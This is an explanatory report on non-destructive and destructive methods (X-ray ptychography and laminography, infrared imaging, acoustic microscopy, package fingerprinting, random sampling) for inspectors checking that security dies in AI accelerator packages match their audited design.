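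Finer detail also requires more X-rays. Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) note in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* that the number of photons needed for a given volume grows as the inverse fourth power of the resolution, so halving the voxel size requires 16 times as many. The source must also shrink to keep the image sharp, and a source half as wide typically emits a quarter as many photons at best. Together, these effects make the scan at least 64 times longer.

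*Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial laboratory instruments typically resolve between 300 nanometres and 1 micrometre on samples that suit the machine. That resolution is enough for bumps and some of the interposer wiring, but nearly all of the wiring inside a modern die is finer. The paper adds that the chip industry has no good option for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres in its own laboratories.

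### Laminography

Laminography changes the geometry to suit flat objects. The chip lies on a tilted turntable, so the beam crosses it at a slant. As the chip rotates, the beam passes through it from all directions around the axis but never along its length, and the length of the beam's path through the chip stays the same. In LamNI, the instrument that Holler and colleagues built at PSI, the beam makes an angle of 61 degrees with the axis of rotation, so the path is always about twice the chip's thickness.

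Some viewing directions are still missing, but fewer than when a CT machine skips the edge-on views of a flat object. Holler and colleagues describe the missing information as a cone instead of a wedge. Depth is still blurrier than width, but the difference is smaller. The sample can also be much wider, because only its thickness has to be small. LamNI can cover an area 12 millimetres square by stitching together patches a tenth of a millimetre across. In a demonstration published with the instrument, the team stitched a single view about half a millimetre square.

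Package thickness is still a strict limit. In *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope*, Nikitin, Mittone and colleagues (2025) adapted a microscope at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States for laminography by putting a 20-degree wedge under its turntable. The microscope forms images with an X-ray lens and resolves 50-nanometre features on a test pattern. Instruments of this kind can finish a scan in minutes, but a lens with 50-nanometre resolution keeps only about 50 micrometres of depth in focus, and a sealed package is millimetres thick.

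### Ptychography, step by step

Most of the finest images come from ptychography, which does without an image-forming lens.

1. The experiment starts with a coherent beam, in which the waves move in step as they do in a laser. The usual source is a synchrotron, a large ring where magnets bend the path of very fast electrons and make them emit X-rays.
2. The beam lights up a small spot on the chip, and a detector several metres behind it records the pattern of scattered X-rays. For their first chip, Levi and Aeppli used spots two micrometres wide and placed the detector about seven metres away.
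3. The stage moves the chip by less than the width of the spot, and the detector records another pattern. Because the spots overlap, each part of the chip contributes to several patterns.
4. A computer reconstructs the picture. The detector measures how bright the X-rays are but loses the relative timing of the waves, which also carries information about the chip. The algorithm starts with a guess at both the chip and the beam, calculates the patterns they would produce, and corrects the guess until it fits all the overlapping measurements.
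5. The operator turns the chip to a new angle and repeats the whole procedure, often hundreds of times. CT or laminography then combines the pictures into a 3D image.

The detail depends on how steady the beam is and how precisely the stage moves. *State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-ray Microscopy for Imaging of Integrated Circuits* (Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe, 2021) describes an early experiment that stopped after the fourth step. The team etched the back of the chip until only ten micrometres remained, then took 70 minutes to produce a flat image of an area 500 by 290 micrometres, with all the wiring layers superimposed. The resolution was 40 nanometres, measured as half the repeat distance of the finest visible pattern, which is roughly the width of one line when lines and gaps are equally wide.

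### From 14.6 nanometres to 4

The PSI group published its first 3D image of a commercial processor in 2017, in *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*. The image shows a piece of an Intel Pentium made with 22-nanometre technology, at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres in every direction. The team bought the processor for about $50, removed its packaging and cut out a cylinder ten micrometres wide. The title calls the method non-destructive because the scan left this cylinder intact.

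Levi and Aeppli acknowledge that cutting out a piece was destructive, and the group built LamNI to avoid it. By late 2018 the group had used it to scan a chip with 16-nanometre FinFET transistors, which have a raised fin of silicon that gives better control of the current. They published the results in 2019. They left the chip in one piece but polished the silicon behind its circuits down to 20 micrometres. An overview scan of an area 300 micrometres square took 30 hours at a resolution of 500 nanometres. A closer scan of a circle 40 micrometres across took 60 hours at 18.9 nanometres, which was fine enough to follow the wiring down to the lowest metal layer.

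After 2017 the group improved its best resolution by only a nanometre or two. The beam was wobbling, according to EPFL's *X-ray world record*, which the researchers discovered when shorter exposures produced sharper scattering patterns. Short exposures contain too few photons to reconstruct a chip, so the researchers took many at each point, sorted them by beam position and added up the ones that matched. This technique, called burst ptychography, reached a resolution of 4 nanometres in 2024. The sample came from an AMD Ryzen processor made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new x ray tech for seeing inside computer chips*. The team used a focused ion beam to cut out a piece less than five micrometres across. Data collection took 40 hours (Physics Today, 2024).

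More recent work hasn't beaten that figure. *BeST* (2026) tests a new way of reconstructing 3D images and includes a scan of a 40-nanometre microcontroller at the PETRA III synchrotron in Hamburg. The researchers exposed the die and thinned it from the back. The scan's voxels are 8.8 nanometres wide, smaller than LamNI's, but its resolution may not be as fine. Holler (2026), in *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS*, describes new optics for the upgraded Swiss Light Source, PSI's synchrotron, and still reports an achieved resolution of 4 nanometres.

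In all of these ptychography experiments, the researchers either cut out a fragment or exposed and thinned the chip, which was necessary at the energies they used. Levi and Aeppli put the penetration depth at around 30 micrometres. If the beam weakens by a factor of e (about 2.7) over that distance, a die half a millimetre thick, tilted as in LamNI, would let through about one photon in 10^15.

Silicon lets more of the beam through at higher energies. At 12.4 keV, the energy used for the microcontroller, a little over 1 percent would get through the same die. But copper absorbs 12.4 keV X-rays within roughly ten micrometres, and a package's substrate contains many layers of copper. The package may also have a lid. At still higher energies, coherent beams are weaker and fine wires give less contrast. Nobody in the published work described here has imaged a die's wiring through a sealed accelerator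 package.

### Tabletop instruments

Inspectors may not be able to take accelerators to a synchrotron, because few countries have a suitable one and a host might object to sending its hardware to another party's facility. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) gives dependence on synchrotrons as the reason for developing a tabletop instrument, and lists checking chips from outside suppliers for unwanted structures among the instrument's uses.

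*Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits using a Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues, 2022) describes the instrument, which comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Sandia National Laboratories. An electron microscope focuses its beam on a platinum film 100 nanometres thick on the back of the chip. The platinum emits X-rays from a spot about 100 nanometres wide. The X-rays spread out through the circuits and cast a greatly magnified shadow on a detector. The instrument resolved wires 160 nanometres wide in six layers of a chip made with 130-nanometre technology. It takes up about two square metres of floor.

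The first detector measured each photon's energy very precisely but collected few photons, so the scan took more than 200 hours. Fonseca and colleagues replaced it with a commercial detector of about four million pixels and imaged the same circuit in just over ten hours. They covered roughly 25 by 10 micrometres at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres, and found that less than two hours of the data would have given an image of similar quality. They could check the result against the chip's design file.

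The tabletop machine needs even more preparation than LamNI. Its magnification of about 25,000 depends on having the X-ray source only ten micrometres from the wiring. The researchers removed all but six of the circuit layers, thinned the silicon to 8.6 micrometres and deposited the platinum directly on it. None of this is possible with a die in a sealed package. Still, the method leaves a flat piece of chip whole, whereas most other laboratory instruments with comparable detail destroy everything outside a region a few micrometres wide, as Nakamura and colleagues point out.

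IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set a more ambitious target in its RAVEN programme (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics). It wanted a tool that could image every layer of a one-square-centimetre chip made with 10-nanometre technology in less than 25 days. At that rate, a security die five millimetres on a side would take about six days. The NIST imaging is several thousand times slower and has coarser resolution.

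### How long a whole security die would take

The published scans cover tiny areas, but their rates give a rough idea of how long it would take to scan a complete security die. The last column of the table extrapolates from each scan by dividing 25 square millimetres by the area scanned and multiplying by the scan time. This assumes one instrument running without a break and a die already thinned or cut up to suit the instrument.

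| Scan | Resolution | Area and time reported | Extrapolated to 5 × 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat image, PSI | 40 nm | 500 × 290 µm in 70 minutes | 8 days |
| LamNI overview | 500 nm | 300 × 300 µm in 30 hours | 11 months |
| NIST tabletop | 75–80 nm | 25 × 10 µm in 10 hours | 115 years |
| LamNI zoom | 18.9 nm | 40 µm circle in 60 hours | 136 years |
| Burst ptychography | 4 nm | 5 µm piece in 40 hours | About 5,800 years |

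The LamNI overview is probably the least reliable guide. The zoomed scan produced almost 380 times as many voxels in twice the time, so something other than a shortage of photons must have slowed the overview. A team that wanted coarse images of large areas could likely scan them faster. The tabletop figure falls to about 23 years with the two-hour scans that Fonseca and colleagues think are possible.

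Stronger sources would shorten all the synchrotron times. Physics Today reported that the upgrade of the Swiss Light Source could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour. The same factor would cut the LamNI zoom from 136 years to a little over three. Holler and colleagues describe how better storage rings, wider-spectrum beams and more efficient optics could together deliver 10,000 times as many useful photons. If photons were the only limit, a complete die at 18.9 nanometres would take five days. With the same increase, Levi and Aeppli expect a square centimetre at 250 nanometres to take less than 30 hours, so a security die would need about a quarter of that.

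These are projections, and the 10,000-fold increase is a product of several improvements that nobody has yet combined in a chip scan. The PSI group's own *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious and concedes that high-resolution X-ray methods are too slow for large-scale microchip inspection. Finer resolution also reduces the depth in focus, which scales with the square of the resolution, but the group's newer reconstruction method extends that depth at least tenfold.

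Software can save time too. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports time savings of up to 9.57-fold using a neural network that incorporates the physics of the measurement. Holler and colleagues suggest using the design file itself to reduce the number of views. This would be risky for an inspector, because the algorithm may fill gaps in the data with the audited layout and could smooth away a small trojan. An inspector should insist on a reconstruction made without the design file, even if it takes longer, and use the file only for the comparison.

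### Radiation dose

X-rays absorbed in a transistor's insulating layers leave trapped charge, which shifts the voltage at which the transistor switches. In flash memory, they can drain the charge that represents the data. Xi and colleagues warn that X-rays can corrupt stored information, but cite no dose at which this happens. The ptychography results don't show whether a chip would still work after scanning either, because a cylinder ten micrometres wide can't be switched on.

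The detector in the NIST scan counted over 40 billion photons, mostly between 4 and 10 keV, that had passed through a patch of about 250 square micrometres. As a rough estimate, the silicon absorbed about a million gray (one gray is one joule per kilogram), not counting the dose from X-rays that missed the detector or from any stray electrons. Ordinary commercial chips typically start to fail between tens of gray and a few thousand, so a die scanned at this level of detail would probably never work again.

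The dose falls steeply in coarser scans because the number of photons follows the same inverse fourth power. Scaling from the NIST figure gives a dose of about 4 gray for a scan that resolves 1.7 micrometres and more than 500 gray for one that resolves 0.5 micrometres. This scaling ignores the higher energies needed to get through a package, so it could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It still suggests that a working accelerator would probably survive a scan of its bumps, and that trying to resolve details much smaller than a micrometre would put it at risk. Somebody would have to measure the effect on real security dies before a host agreed to such scans.

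If the die stores its keys or firmware in flash, or derives its key from a PUF that depends on finely balanced transistors, X-rays could also make it fail the electrical test. An inspector would want to run a challenge-response test both before and after the scan. Otherwise the host could blame a failure on the X-rays.

Large doses can also deform the sample and blur the image. According to Holler and colleagues, a flat chip in a laminography machine withstands this much better than an isolated pillar, and the software can correct for small movements.

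### What X-rays can find in a sealed package

On an intact package, today's instruments are most useful for checking coarse structure. An inspector could confirm that a die of the right size sits in the right place, that its bumps match the audited map, and that nobody has added a component. To pass, a host that substituted a security die of another design would have to match the audited die's outline and all of its roughly 15,600 bumps.

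| Discrepancy | Sealed package, today | Cut-out or thinned sample |
|---|---|---|
| Die of another design | Yes, if its size, position or bumps differ | Yes |
| Unrecorded twin from the same masks | No | No, except by chance differences |
| Bypass in the wiring | Missing or extra bumps, and some interposer wiring | Yes, in the area scanned |
| Changed circuits | No | Yes, in the area scanned and if large enough to resolve |
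| Changed keys, fuses or firmware | No | Possibly a blown fuse, but no stored charge |

Even the coarse checks are harder if the security die isn't beside the compute die. If it is under a compute die, its image has to be separated from the wiring of both dies, and the hybrid bonds between them contain no solder to make them stand out. If it is at the base of a memory stack, the vertical connections of all the memory layers overlap it in the image. Larger packages will worsen views at steep angles.

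The inspector also needs the interposer's design to recognise a bypass in an image, and the interposer's maker may withhold it. Comparing packages with each other would reveal one that differs from the rest, but not a change that the host made to all 10,000. Xi and colleagues add that even comparison with a known-good sample can be inconclusive, because a difference between two measurements can come from noise or a slightly different magnification as easily as from tampering.

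X-ray imaging complements challenge-response fairly well in a sealed package. Checking for a recorded key rules out an identical die whose key was not recorded, which no image can distinguish from the audited one. An X-ray image of the bumps tests part of the die's connection that a signature does not. Neither method detects a trojan that was in the masks before the audit. Ptychography could detect one if it covered the right few micrometres, but the inspector would have to open the package and either know where to look or spend years imaging the whole die.

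## The case for infrared and acoustic imaging

Detailed X-ray scans take so long that an inspector could scan very few dies. Some engineers would rather take a quick, low-resolution image of every package. Suppose the host has replaced the security die in 10 of the 10,000 accelerators. An inspector who opens 50 packages at random, and always recognises a wrong die, has about a 5 percent chance of picking one of the 10. An inspector who examines all 10,000 with a method that has only a 50 percent chance of detecting each replacement has a 99.9 percent chance of catching at least one.

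The second figure applies only if the method misses replacements at random. A host that understands the method could look for a replacement die that always passes. If it found one, even examining every package would not detect the replacement. The case for cheap imaging therefore depends on how hard it is to make another die look like the audited one.

### Seeing through the back of a die

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer in Singapore, wants people to be able to check the chips in their own devices. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) objects that other inspection methods leave a gap between checking a chip and using it. Either a laboratory destroys a similar chip and the owner has to trust that the two match, or the owner sends the chip to a distant facility and has to trust everyone who handles it on the way back. IRIS inspects the chip the owner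 will use, already soldered to a circuit board.

Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent in the infrared, between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. In a flip-chip package, the die's circuits face down, so its plain back faces the camera. Infrared light enters the back, reflects off the metal layer closest to the transistors and returns to the camera. At 1,000 nanometres, an ordinary camera sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity, and 0.3 millimetres of silicon passes about a tenth of the light, so the image is roughly 100 times fainter than one in visible light. Huang compensates with a brighter lamp and exposures of several seconds.

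The first bunniestudios setup used two 1,070-nanometre LEDs and a digital camera without its infrared-blocking filter. Shorter wavelengths produce too much glare from the die's surface, and the camera's sensor barely responds beyond 1,100 nanometres. *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, the version of the paper on his blog, describes a $180 inspection camera as good enough for a start.

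One of the first images shows a 3.9-millimetre-wide touchscreen controller from an old iPhone at 1.67 micrometres per pixel. The memory arrays and data converters are easy to pick out, and the general-purpose logic appears as a textured area. Huang reached 1.13 micrometres per pixel on a 55-nanometre chip with a polished back, and could see individual transistors in the large circuits that drive the chip's external connections.

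Infrared imaging can't separate details much smaller than the wavelength of the light. The smallest distance a lens can resolve is roughly λ/(2NA), where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. In air NA can't exceed 1, so at a wavelength of about 1 micrometre even a perfect lens couldn't resolve details smaller than about half a micrometre. A logic gate made with 28-nanometre technology is about 0.8 micrometres tall and shows up as a smudge.

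By 2024 Huang had automated the process. *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, from bunniestudios, describes a camera and microscope on an open-source motion platform, with two 1,050-nanometre lights that can shine from different angles. The machine focuses itself and photographs the chip in overlapping tiles 0.8 millimetres wide, which software stitches together. *IRIS*, bunnie's slides from a talk that December, gives the cost as about €5,000, or less than €300 for a manually adjusted version. Each tile takes under ten seconds, and stitching 200 of them takes 10 to 15 minutes plus some manual cleanup.

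A security die five millimetres on a side would need about 200 tiles, which would take half an hour to photograph. Ten machines running continuously could photograph 10,000 dies in a little over three weeks, with about €50,000 of equipment. Removing and refitting the coolers would probably take more work than the photography.

### Covering every size

Huang pairs infrared images with an electrical self-test and doesn't claim that the images alone can verify a chip. The self-test is usually a scan chain, which links the chip's storage elements so that a tester can load a pattern of bits, let the logic act on it and read out the result. Factories use scan chains to find manufacturing defects. The test is good at checking small clusters of gates, but a deliberately altered circuit could behave correctly during the test and differently afterwards.

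To fake the self-test, an altered circuit needs extra logic to recognise the test and produce the expected answers. That logic takes up space. In Huang's scheme, an infrared image rules out large and medium-sized additions, and the self-test checks the fine circuitry that the image can't resolve. If the smallest circuit that can fake the test is large enough for the image to reveal, an altered die must fail one check or the other.

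How well this works depends on the size of the gates. On a 130-nanometre chip, Huang could lay the design file over the image and match the smudges to individual gates, and he thinks a complete count is realistic. On a 22-nanometre chip, a gate may be only a few pixels across, but he estimates that the image could still rule out hidden additions larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). On the most advanced processes, he expects that threshold to rise to hundreds of gates.

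Memory is easier to check because it comes in regular blocks. The Baochip-1x, a microcontroller with a partly open design, is packaged to allow infrared inspection. CNX Software's *Dabao board features open-source hardware Baochip-1x RISC-V MCU (Crowdfunding)* (2026) reports that it went on sale in 2026 on boards starting at $9.50. In bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), Huang counts the chip's memory blocks and finds that they match the source code. He can also count the columns in each block from the circuits at its edge, but has to infer the number of rows.

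The images came from a commercial laser microscope with better contrast than Huang's own machine, though he says a homemade one resolves many of the same details. He concludes that inspection reduces the amount of memory a chip could hide from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes at most. Someone with enough control over the factory to redesign a memory block might add a single row unnoticed. Huang first gives even odds of detecting such a row, then says detection is probably possible at 22 nanometres.

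He argues that even imperfect inspection could deter cheating, because planting a trojan is expensive and much less attractive if someone might find it. That reasoning fits the covert adversary that Petrie and Aarne describe.

### What the argument requires

The self-test has to be hard to fake. In his 2023 paper, Huang gives logic locking as an example of a test that is easy to fake. It makes the chip work only with a secret key, and anyone who knows the key can defeat it with a few gates. He prefers a test that mixes data from normal operation into a checksum, because faking the result then requires extra storage for every bit involved. For a 28-nanometre chip, he estimated that a few bits would make the extra circuitry visible. That looks optimistic given his later estimate that a couple of dozen flip-flops might go unnoticed at 22 nanometres. Image quality also matters, since the back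 of the 22-nanometre chip was only ground, which left fine ridges that blurred the picture.

Additions are harder to see if they are scattered across the die. Huang suggests running the tests at high speed and measuring signal delays, which would force any extra logic to sit close to the circuits it imitates. Designers often leave unconnected spare gates on a chip so that they can fix mistakes cheaply, but a later wiring change could put those gates to other uses, so he recommends connecting all of them to the scan chain.

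Infrared imaging can miss changes that add no gates. It shows little of the upper wiring, and Huang concedes in his slides that a targeted change to the middle metal layers would not alter the image. Changes to a transistor's doping (the impurities that control how it conducts) are also invisible in infrared, and he says that X-ray ptychography and electron microscopes would miss them too. Either the self-test alone would have to catch such changes, or the designers would have to harden the circuit so that any change useful to an attacker needed more space.

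A scan chain also poses a risk on a security die because it can read out everything the chip stores, including its private key. Manufacturers therefore often disable scan chains permanently after testing. Huang suggests letting the buyer run the test and then disable the scan chain, but the inspector needs the test to work after assembly, perhaps for years. The designers could keep the private key and the circuits that generate it out of the scan chain's reach, but that would leave some of the most sensitive circuits untested.

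The manufacturing process also has to work with infrared imaging. The silicon should have a polished back and light doping, as TSMC's usually does. Huang found that the heavily doped silicon he associates with Intel scatters too much light. He favours 22- or 28-nanometre technology for security chips, which he considers fast enough for storing keys and encrypting data. An interlock that handles the traffic between a compute die and its memory may need to be much faster. Gates at 22 nanometres are also roughly ten times as large in area as those on a current compute die. Giving the security die more work therefore increases the pressure to build it on a process that is hard to check with infrared imaging.

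Huang's paper, posts and slides rely on images of ordinary chips and on estimates of how altered ones would differ. They report no blind trial with altered and unaltered chips, so the method has no measured detection or false-alarm rate. The automatic gate counter that would make a large inspection practical was still in development in 2024. Still, IRIS could catch a sizeable trojan added to the masks before production, which challenge-response can't, because the additional gates might be visible when the inspector compared an image with the published layout.

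### Other ways to use infrared light

*Detecting Hardware Trojans using backside optical imaging of embedded watermarks* (Zhou, Adato and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to make small changes easier to see. The filler cells that occupy unused space between gates are redesigned to strongly reflect near-infrared light. They form a bright pattern across the die, which would be disturbed if gates were added in their place. This approach seems well suited to a security die because its designers can choose the filler.

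Designers build chips from a limited library of standard gates. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) proposes photographing the gates at several wavelengths and identifying each type by how it reflects light, without resolving its shape. This would avoid the need for powerful lenses, which give finer detail but cover only a tiny area at a time, but the paper demonstrates the idea only in theory. Shi, Vashistha and colleagues combined electrical testing with imaging in *Golden Gates* (2019), as Huang does, but they first thinned the back of the die, which an inspector couldn't do to a working accelerator.

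Infrared cameras can also record heat. In lock-in thermography, the operator heats a package periodically and looks for temperature changes at the same frequency, which reveals signals far weaker than the camera's noise. *Recent Progress in Structural Integrity Evaluation of Microelectronic Packaging* (Meshki Zadeh, Brand and Dehghan-Niri, 2025) cites work that located heat-producing defects inside stacked dies to within micrometres. However, faults at different depths can produce similar patterns on the surface, and finding a hot defect is easier than recognising a circuit.

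### What covers the silicon in an accelerator

IRIS needs a clear view of the die's back. Nvidia sold the A100 and H100 without lids, so removing the cooler and the thermal material exposes the backs of the processor and the memory stacks. Other accelerators have lids, and more may need them as packages grow, because a lid helps keep a large package flat. An inspector would have to check whether each model has a lid.

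The security die may be hidden even in a package without a lid. Packaging plants commonly fill the gaps between dies with mould compound, an opaque epoxy, and grind the top flat until the silicon shows. A security die thinner than its neighbours would stay buried in the epoxy. Metal on the back of the die also defeats IRIS, as Huang confirmed on his blog. Some thermal materials need a metal coating on the silicon, and the newest processors are beginning to carry power through wiring on the back of the die.

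Ultrasound copes better with some of these obstacles:

| Material above the security die | Effect on infrared | Effect on ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal paste or pad | Blocks it until somebody cleans the die | Absorbs most of the high frequencies |
| Metal lid | Blocks it | Lets low frequencies through, with coarse detail |
| Mould compound | Blocks it | Weakens and scatters the signal |
| Thin metal coating | Blocks it | Has little effect |
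| A compute die | Its wiring blocks the view | Adds overlapping echoes |
| A memory stack | Its wiring blocks the view | Adds many overlapping echoes |

IRIS is therefore most useful when the security die sits beside the compute die with its back exposed. Even then, the die's own wiring hides the microbumps and interposer underneath. The image can help identify the die, but it provides no evidence of what the die is connected to.

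Terahertz waves, which lie between infrared and microwaves, pass through many plastics that block infrared. In *AI-Driven Non-Destructive Characterization for Advanced Packaging*, Craig and Asadi used them to image an Nvidia P100, an older accelerator with its memory on an interposer. Different frequencies showed different internal features. Metal blocks the waves, and at one terahertz their wavelength in air is 0.3 millimetres, which is too long to resolve circuits.

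### Pulses, echoes and time gates

Acoustic microscopy shows how well the parts of a package are joined. The package sits under water, which carries the sound, while a transducer moves back and forth above it. At each point the transducer sends a short, focused pulse of ultrasound and then records the echoes. The share of the pulse's amplitude that reflects from a boundary is

*R* = (*Z*₂ − *Z*₁) / (*Z*₂ + *Z*₁)

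where *Z* is a material's density multiplied by its speed of sound. In standard units, *Z* is about 20 million for silicon and about 400 for air. At an air gap under a die, *R* is therefore very close to −1, so nearly the whole pulse comes back, with its peaks and troughs reversed. Where silicon is perfectly bonded to silicon, *R* is zero and there is no echo.

The delay of an echo gives the depth of the surface that reflected it. Sound travels through silicon at about 8,400 metres per second, so the echo from the underside of a die 0.7 millimetres thick arrives 167 nanoseconds after the echo from its top. The operator sets a time gate, a short window around that delay, and ignores everything outside it. Plotting the strongest echo within the gate at each point produces a flat image of one layer, and moving the gate produces an image of another. The inspector could also use the delay to calculate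 the die's thickness and compare it with the audited reference. A timing error of one nanosecond changes the calculated thickness by about four micrometres.

The detail in an acoustic image depends on the wavelength, which is the speed of sound divided by the frequency. Meshki Zadeh and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a defect larger than half a wavelength is highly likely to show up.

| Frequency | Wavelength in silicon | Half a wavelength |
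|---|---|---|
| 50 MHz | 168 µm | 84 µm |
| 100 MHz | 84 µm | 42 µm |
| 230 MHz | 37 µm | 18 µm |
| 1,000 MHz | 8.4 µm | 4.2 µm |

Most studies in the review use between 50 and 230 megahertz. At the upper end, a defect is likely to show only if it is at least about as wide as a microbump. Higher frequencies give sharper images but penetrate much less deeply. In one comparison, a 300-megahertz transducer resolved details 10 to 15 micrometres wide, while a 1.12-gigahertz transducer resolved details of about one micrometre. The second had a focal length of only 80 micrometres, too short to reach the underside of a die several hundred micrometres thick. Laboratories that work at these frequencies often have to remove or thin part of the package first.

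Acoustic microscopy can detect an air gap far thinner than the wavelength if the gap is wide enough, because even a thin layer of air reflects sound strongly. In hybrid-bonded test samples, gigahertz acoustic microscopes detected deliberate gaps only 100 nanometres thick.

### Signs of a replaced die

Replacing a security die after assembly requires breaking and replacing its joints and the underfill, the epoxy around the microbumps. This can leave voids, cracks or delamination (separated layers), all of which produce strong echoes in acoustic imaging. Absorption X-rays may miss a thin separation between layers because hardly any material is missing. A gap under a microbump could also show that one of the security die's connections is open, which is modest evidence about the wiring.

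Voids and delamination don't prove tampering, because new packages can contain voids and years of heating and cooling in a data centre can cause delamination. Inspectors would need images of undisturbed packages with a similar history to know what is normal. A die substituted before assembly would be harder to detect from these signs, because the packaging plant would attach it in the usual way and its joints would look normal.

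Acoustic images can't identify the die's circuits either. A 28-nanometre logic gate is more than 40 times smaller than the wavelength at 230 megahertz, and the wiring layers are so thin in total that they reflect sound roughly as a single boundary. A security die of a different design would pass if it had the right outline, thickness and bumps.

Stacked dies make the echoes harder to separate. The layers in a memory stack are often about 50 micrometres thick, so a pulse crosses one and returns in about 12 nanoseconds. A pulse of two full waves lasts 20 nanoseconds at 100 megahertz and nearly 9 at 230 megahertz, so echoes from the top and bottom of a layer overlap at the lower frequency and almost touch at the higher one. Some of the sound also bounces within the upper layers and returns at the same time as echoes from deeper down. Bumps and underfill add their own echoes, and Meshki Zadeh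 and colleagues report solder echoes lasting 30 nanoseconds and underfill echoes lasting 10. Well-made hybrid bonds, by contrast, reflect so little sound that two dies may look like a single piece of silicon.

Software can separate some of these echoes. One group described in the same review trained a neural network that incorporates the physics of sound waves and used it to remove noise from images of GPU packages built with CoWoS. Another reported 99.71 percent accuracy in classifying flip-chip defects, with the help of artificial training images. Both results concern manufacturing defects, and neither shows whether the software would recognise a carefully replaced die.

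Speed is less of an advantage than it first appears. Xi and colleagues say that acoustic microscopy takes minutes for a sample about a centimetre across, and warn that the liquid used might damage the sample. A package 69 millimetres square has nearly 50 times the area of a one-centimetre square, although the inspector could scan only the part around the security die. X-ray machines are also getting faster. Craig and Asadi list one in their laboratory that takes 3D images at a resolution of 0.5 micrometres in under 15 minutes. It accepts samples up to 300 millimetres across, though a single scan at that resolution presumably covers only a small part of a sample that large.

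### Counterfeits and acoustic fingerprints

Electronics manufacturers already use acoustic microscopes to find counterfeit chips. Warad, Sangthamma and colleagues, at the manufacturer Celestica, describe two counterfeits that it intercepted in a broker's deliveries in 2008. Its inspectors combined acoustic and X-ray imaging with a surface inspection, then opened the packages to look at the dies. *Counterfeit identification method of plastic encapsulated microcircuits using scanning acoustic microscope* (2018) also tests its method on a real case. Individual cases show that the technique can work, but they don't establish an error rate.

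Counterfeit detection also differs from treaty inspection because most counterfeiters want to make money from old or relabelled parts and have little reason to perfect the inside of the package. According to Circuits Assembly, identification is much easier with genuine parts for comparison. An inspector would have those, but the host would have far more skill and money than a dishonest broker.

A fingerprint allows a stronger comparison because it identifies an individual package. In *COUNTERFOIL*, Dhanuskodi, Li and Holcomb photographed the surfaces of chip packages with inexpensive cameras and used the natural texture to identify each package. They tumbled chips with silicon carbide grit to test whether the texture survived wear. They also found that even someone with the original mould would have limited success in copying a package. An accelerator with exposed silicon or a metal lid has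 less of this texture, and a surface fingerprint can't show whether someone has changed what is underneath.

*BumpPrint*, a conference paper presented in October 2026, describes a way to fingerprint a package by its internal solder bumps. Software finds each bump in an acoustic image, measures its brightness and shape, and assigns it to one of several types. The map of bump types is the fingerprint, and the software compares two maps by counting the positions where they differ. Repeated scans of the same package gave similar maps, different packages gave clearly different ones, and heating and cooling the packages didn't cause any to be misidentified.

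The abstract describes experiments on "several" ball-grid packages, a common type with solder balls on the underside, but gives neither the exact number nor an error rate. If there were ten packages, they would give 45 different pairs to compare. Finding no false matches among those pairs would still be consistent with a true rate above 6 percent, even if the pairs were independent. Solder balls are also much larger than the microbumps under a security die. The die's roughly 15,600 microbumps could form a very distinctive map, but only if the microscope can measure bumps 20 micrometres wide through the full thickness of the die.

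The bumps take their final form during assembly, so inspectors can't record this fingerprint when they audit the bare security die and have to record it from the finished package. A later match would show that the security die is still attached by the same joints as when inspectors recorded the fingerprint, but it would provide no evidence that the packaging plant had attached the right die.

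## The case for opening a random sample

An inspector can't see the security die's individual gates or lower wiring without opening the package. According to Xi and colleagues, the most reliable and comprehensive check is to take a chip apart layer by layer and reconstruct its design, though this is slow, expensive and dependent on specialists. *ZTEE*, a post on chip supply chains by the cryptocurrency research organisation Flashbots, also treats destructive analysis as the state of the art. On this view, an inspector must look at the circuits to establish whether a die conforms to its audited design.

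The examination destroys the die, so the inspector has to rely on random selection to draw conclusions about the unopened packages. If the host can't predict which packages the inspector will open, it can't keep the altered ones out of the sample. The more packages the inspector opens, the stronger the evidence a clean sample provides about the rest. But a trojan in the factory's masks would be in every die printed from them, so a single teardown could expose it if the images are good enough.

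### Drawing the sample

Petrie and Aarne describe scanning randomly selected chips as one of several ways to build trust that nobody has added a backdoor. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on Flashbots' forum, sketches how such a check might work. The participants wanted a result that would persuade many buyers at once without requiring anyone to trust the manufacturer. The manufacturer would register every chip in a batch on a public ledger. Laboratories would take apart chips chosen by a public source of random numbers and publish their results. Buyers would then be randomly assigned chips from the rest of the batch, so nobody could steer an altered chip to a particular customer.

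The notes also suggest mixing some deliberately altered chips into the batch. The manufacturer would commit to a hidden list of them in advance, so a laboratory that passed every chip without inspecting it would risk being caught when the list was revealed. The participants say they didn't finish the protocol. They hadn't settled what should happen if a laboratory misses an altered chip or flags one that isn't on the list, and they worried that asking a manufacturer to make altered chips could create new openings for an attack.

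Two governments could draw a sample without a public ledger. Each would choose a random number between 0 and 9,999, add a long random string to prevent guessing, and publish a hash of the two together. Both would then reveal their numbers, and the last four digits of the sum would identify the package. Neither side can predict the result as long as the other's number is random and stays secret until the reveal. The draw should happen after the host has installed the accelerators, and the inspector has to secure the chosen package at once. Otherwise the host could swap it for a good one.

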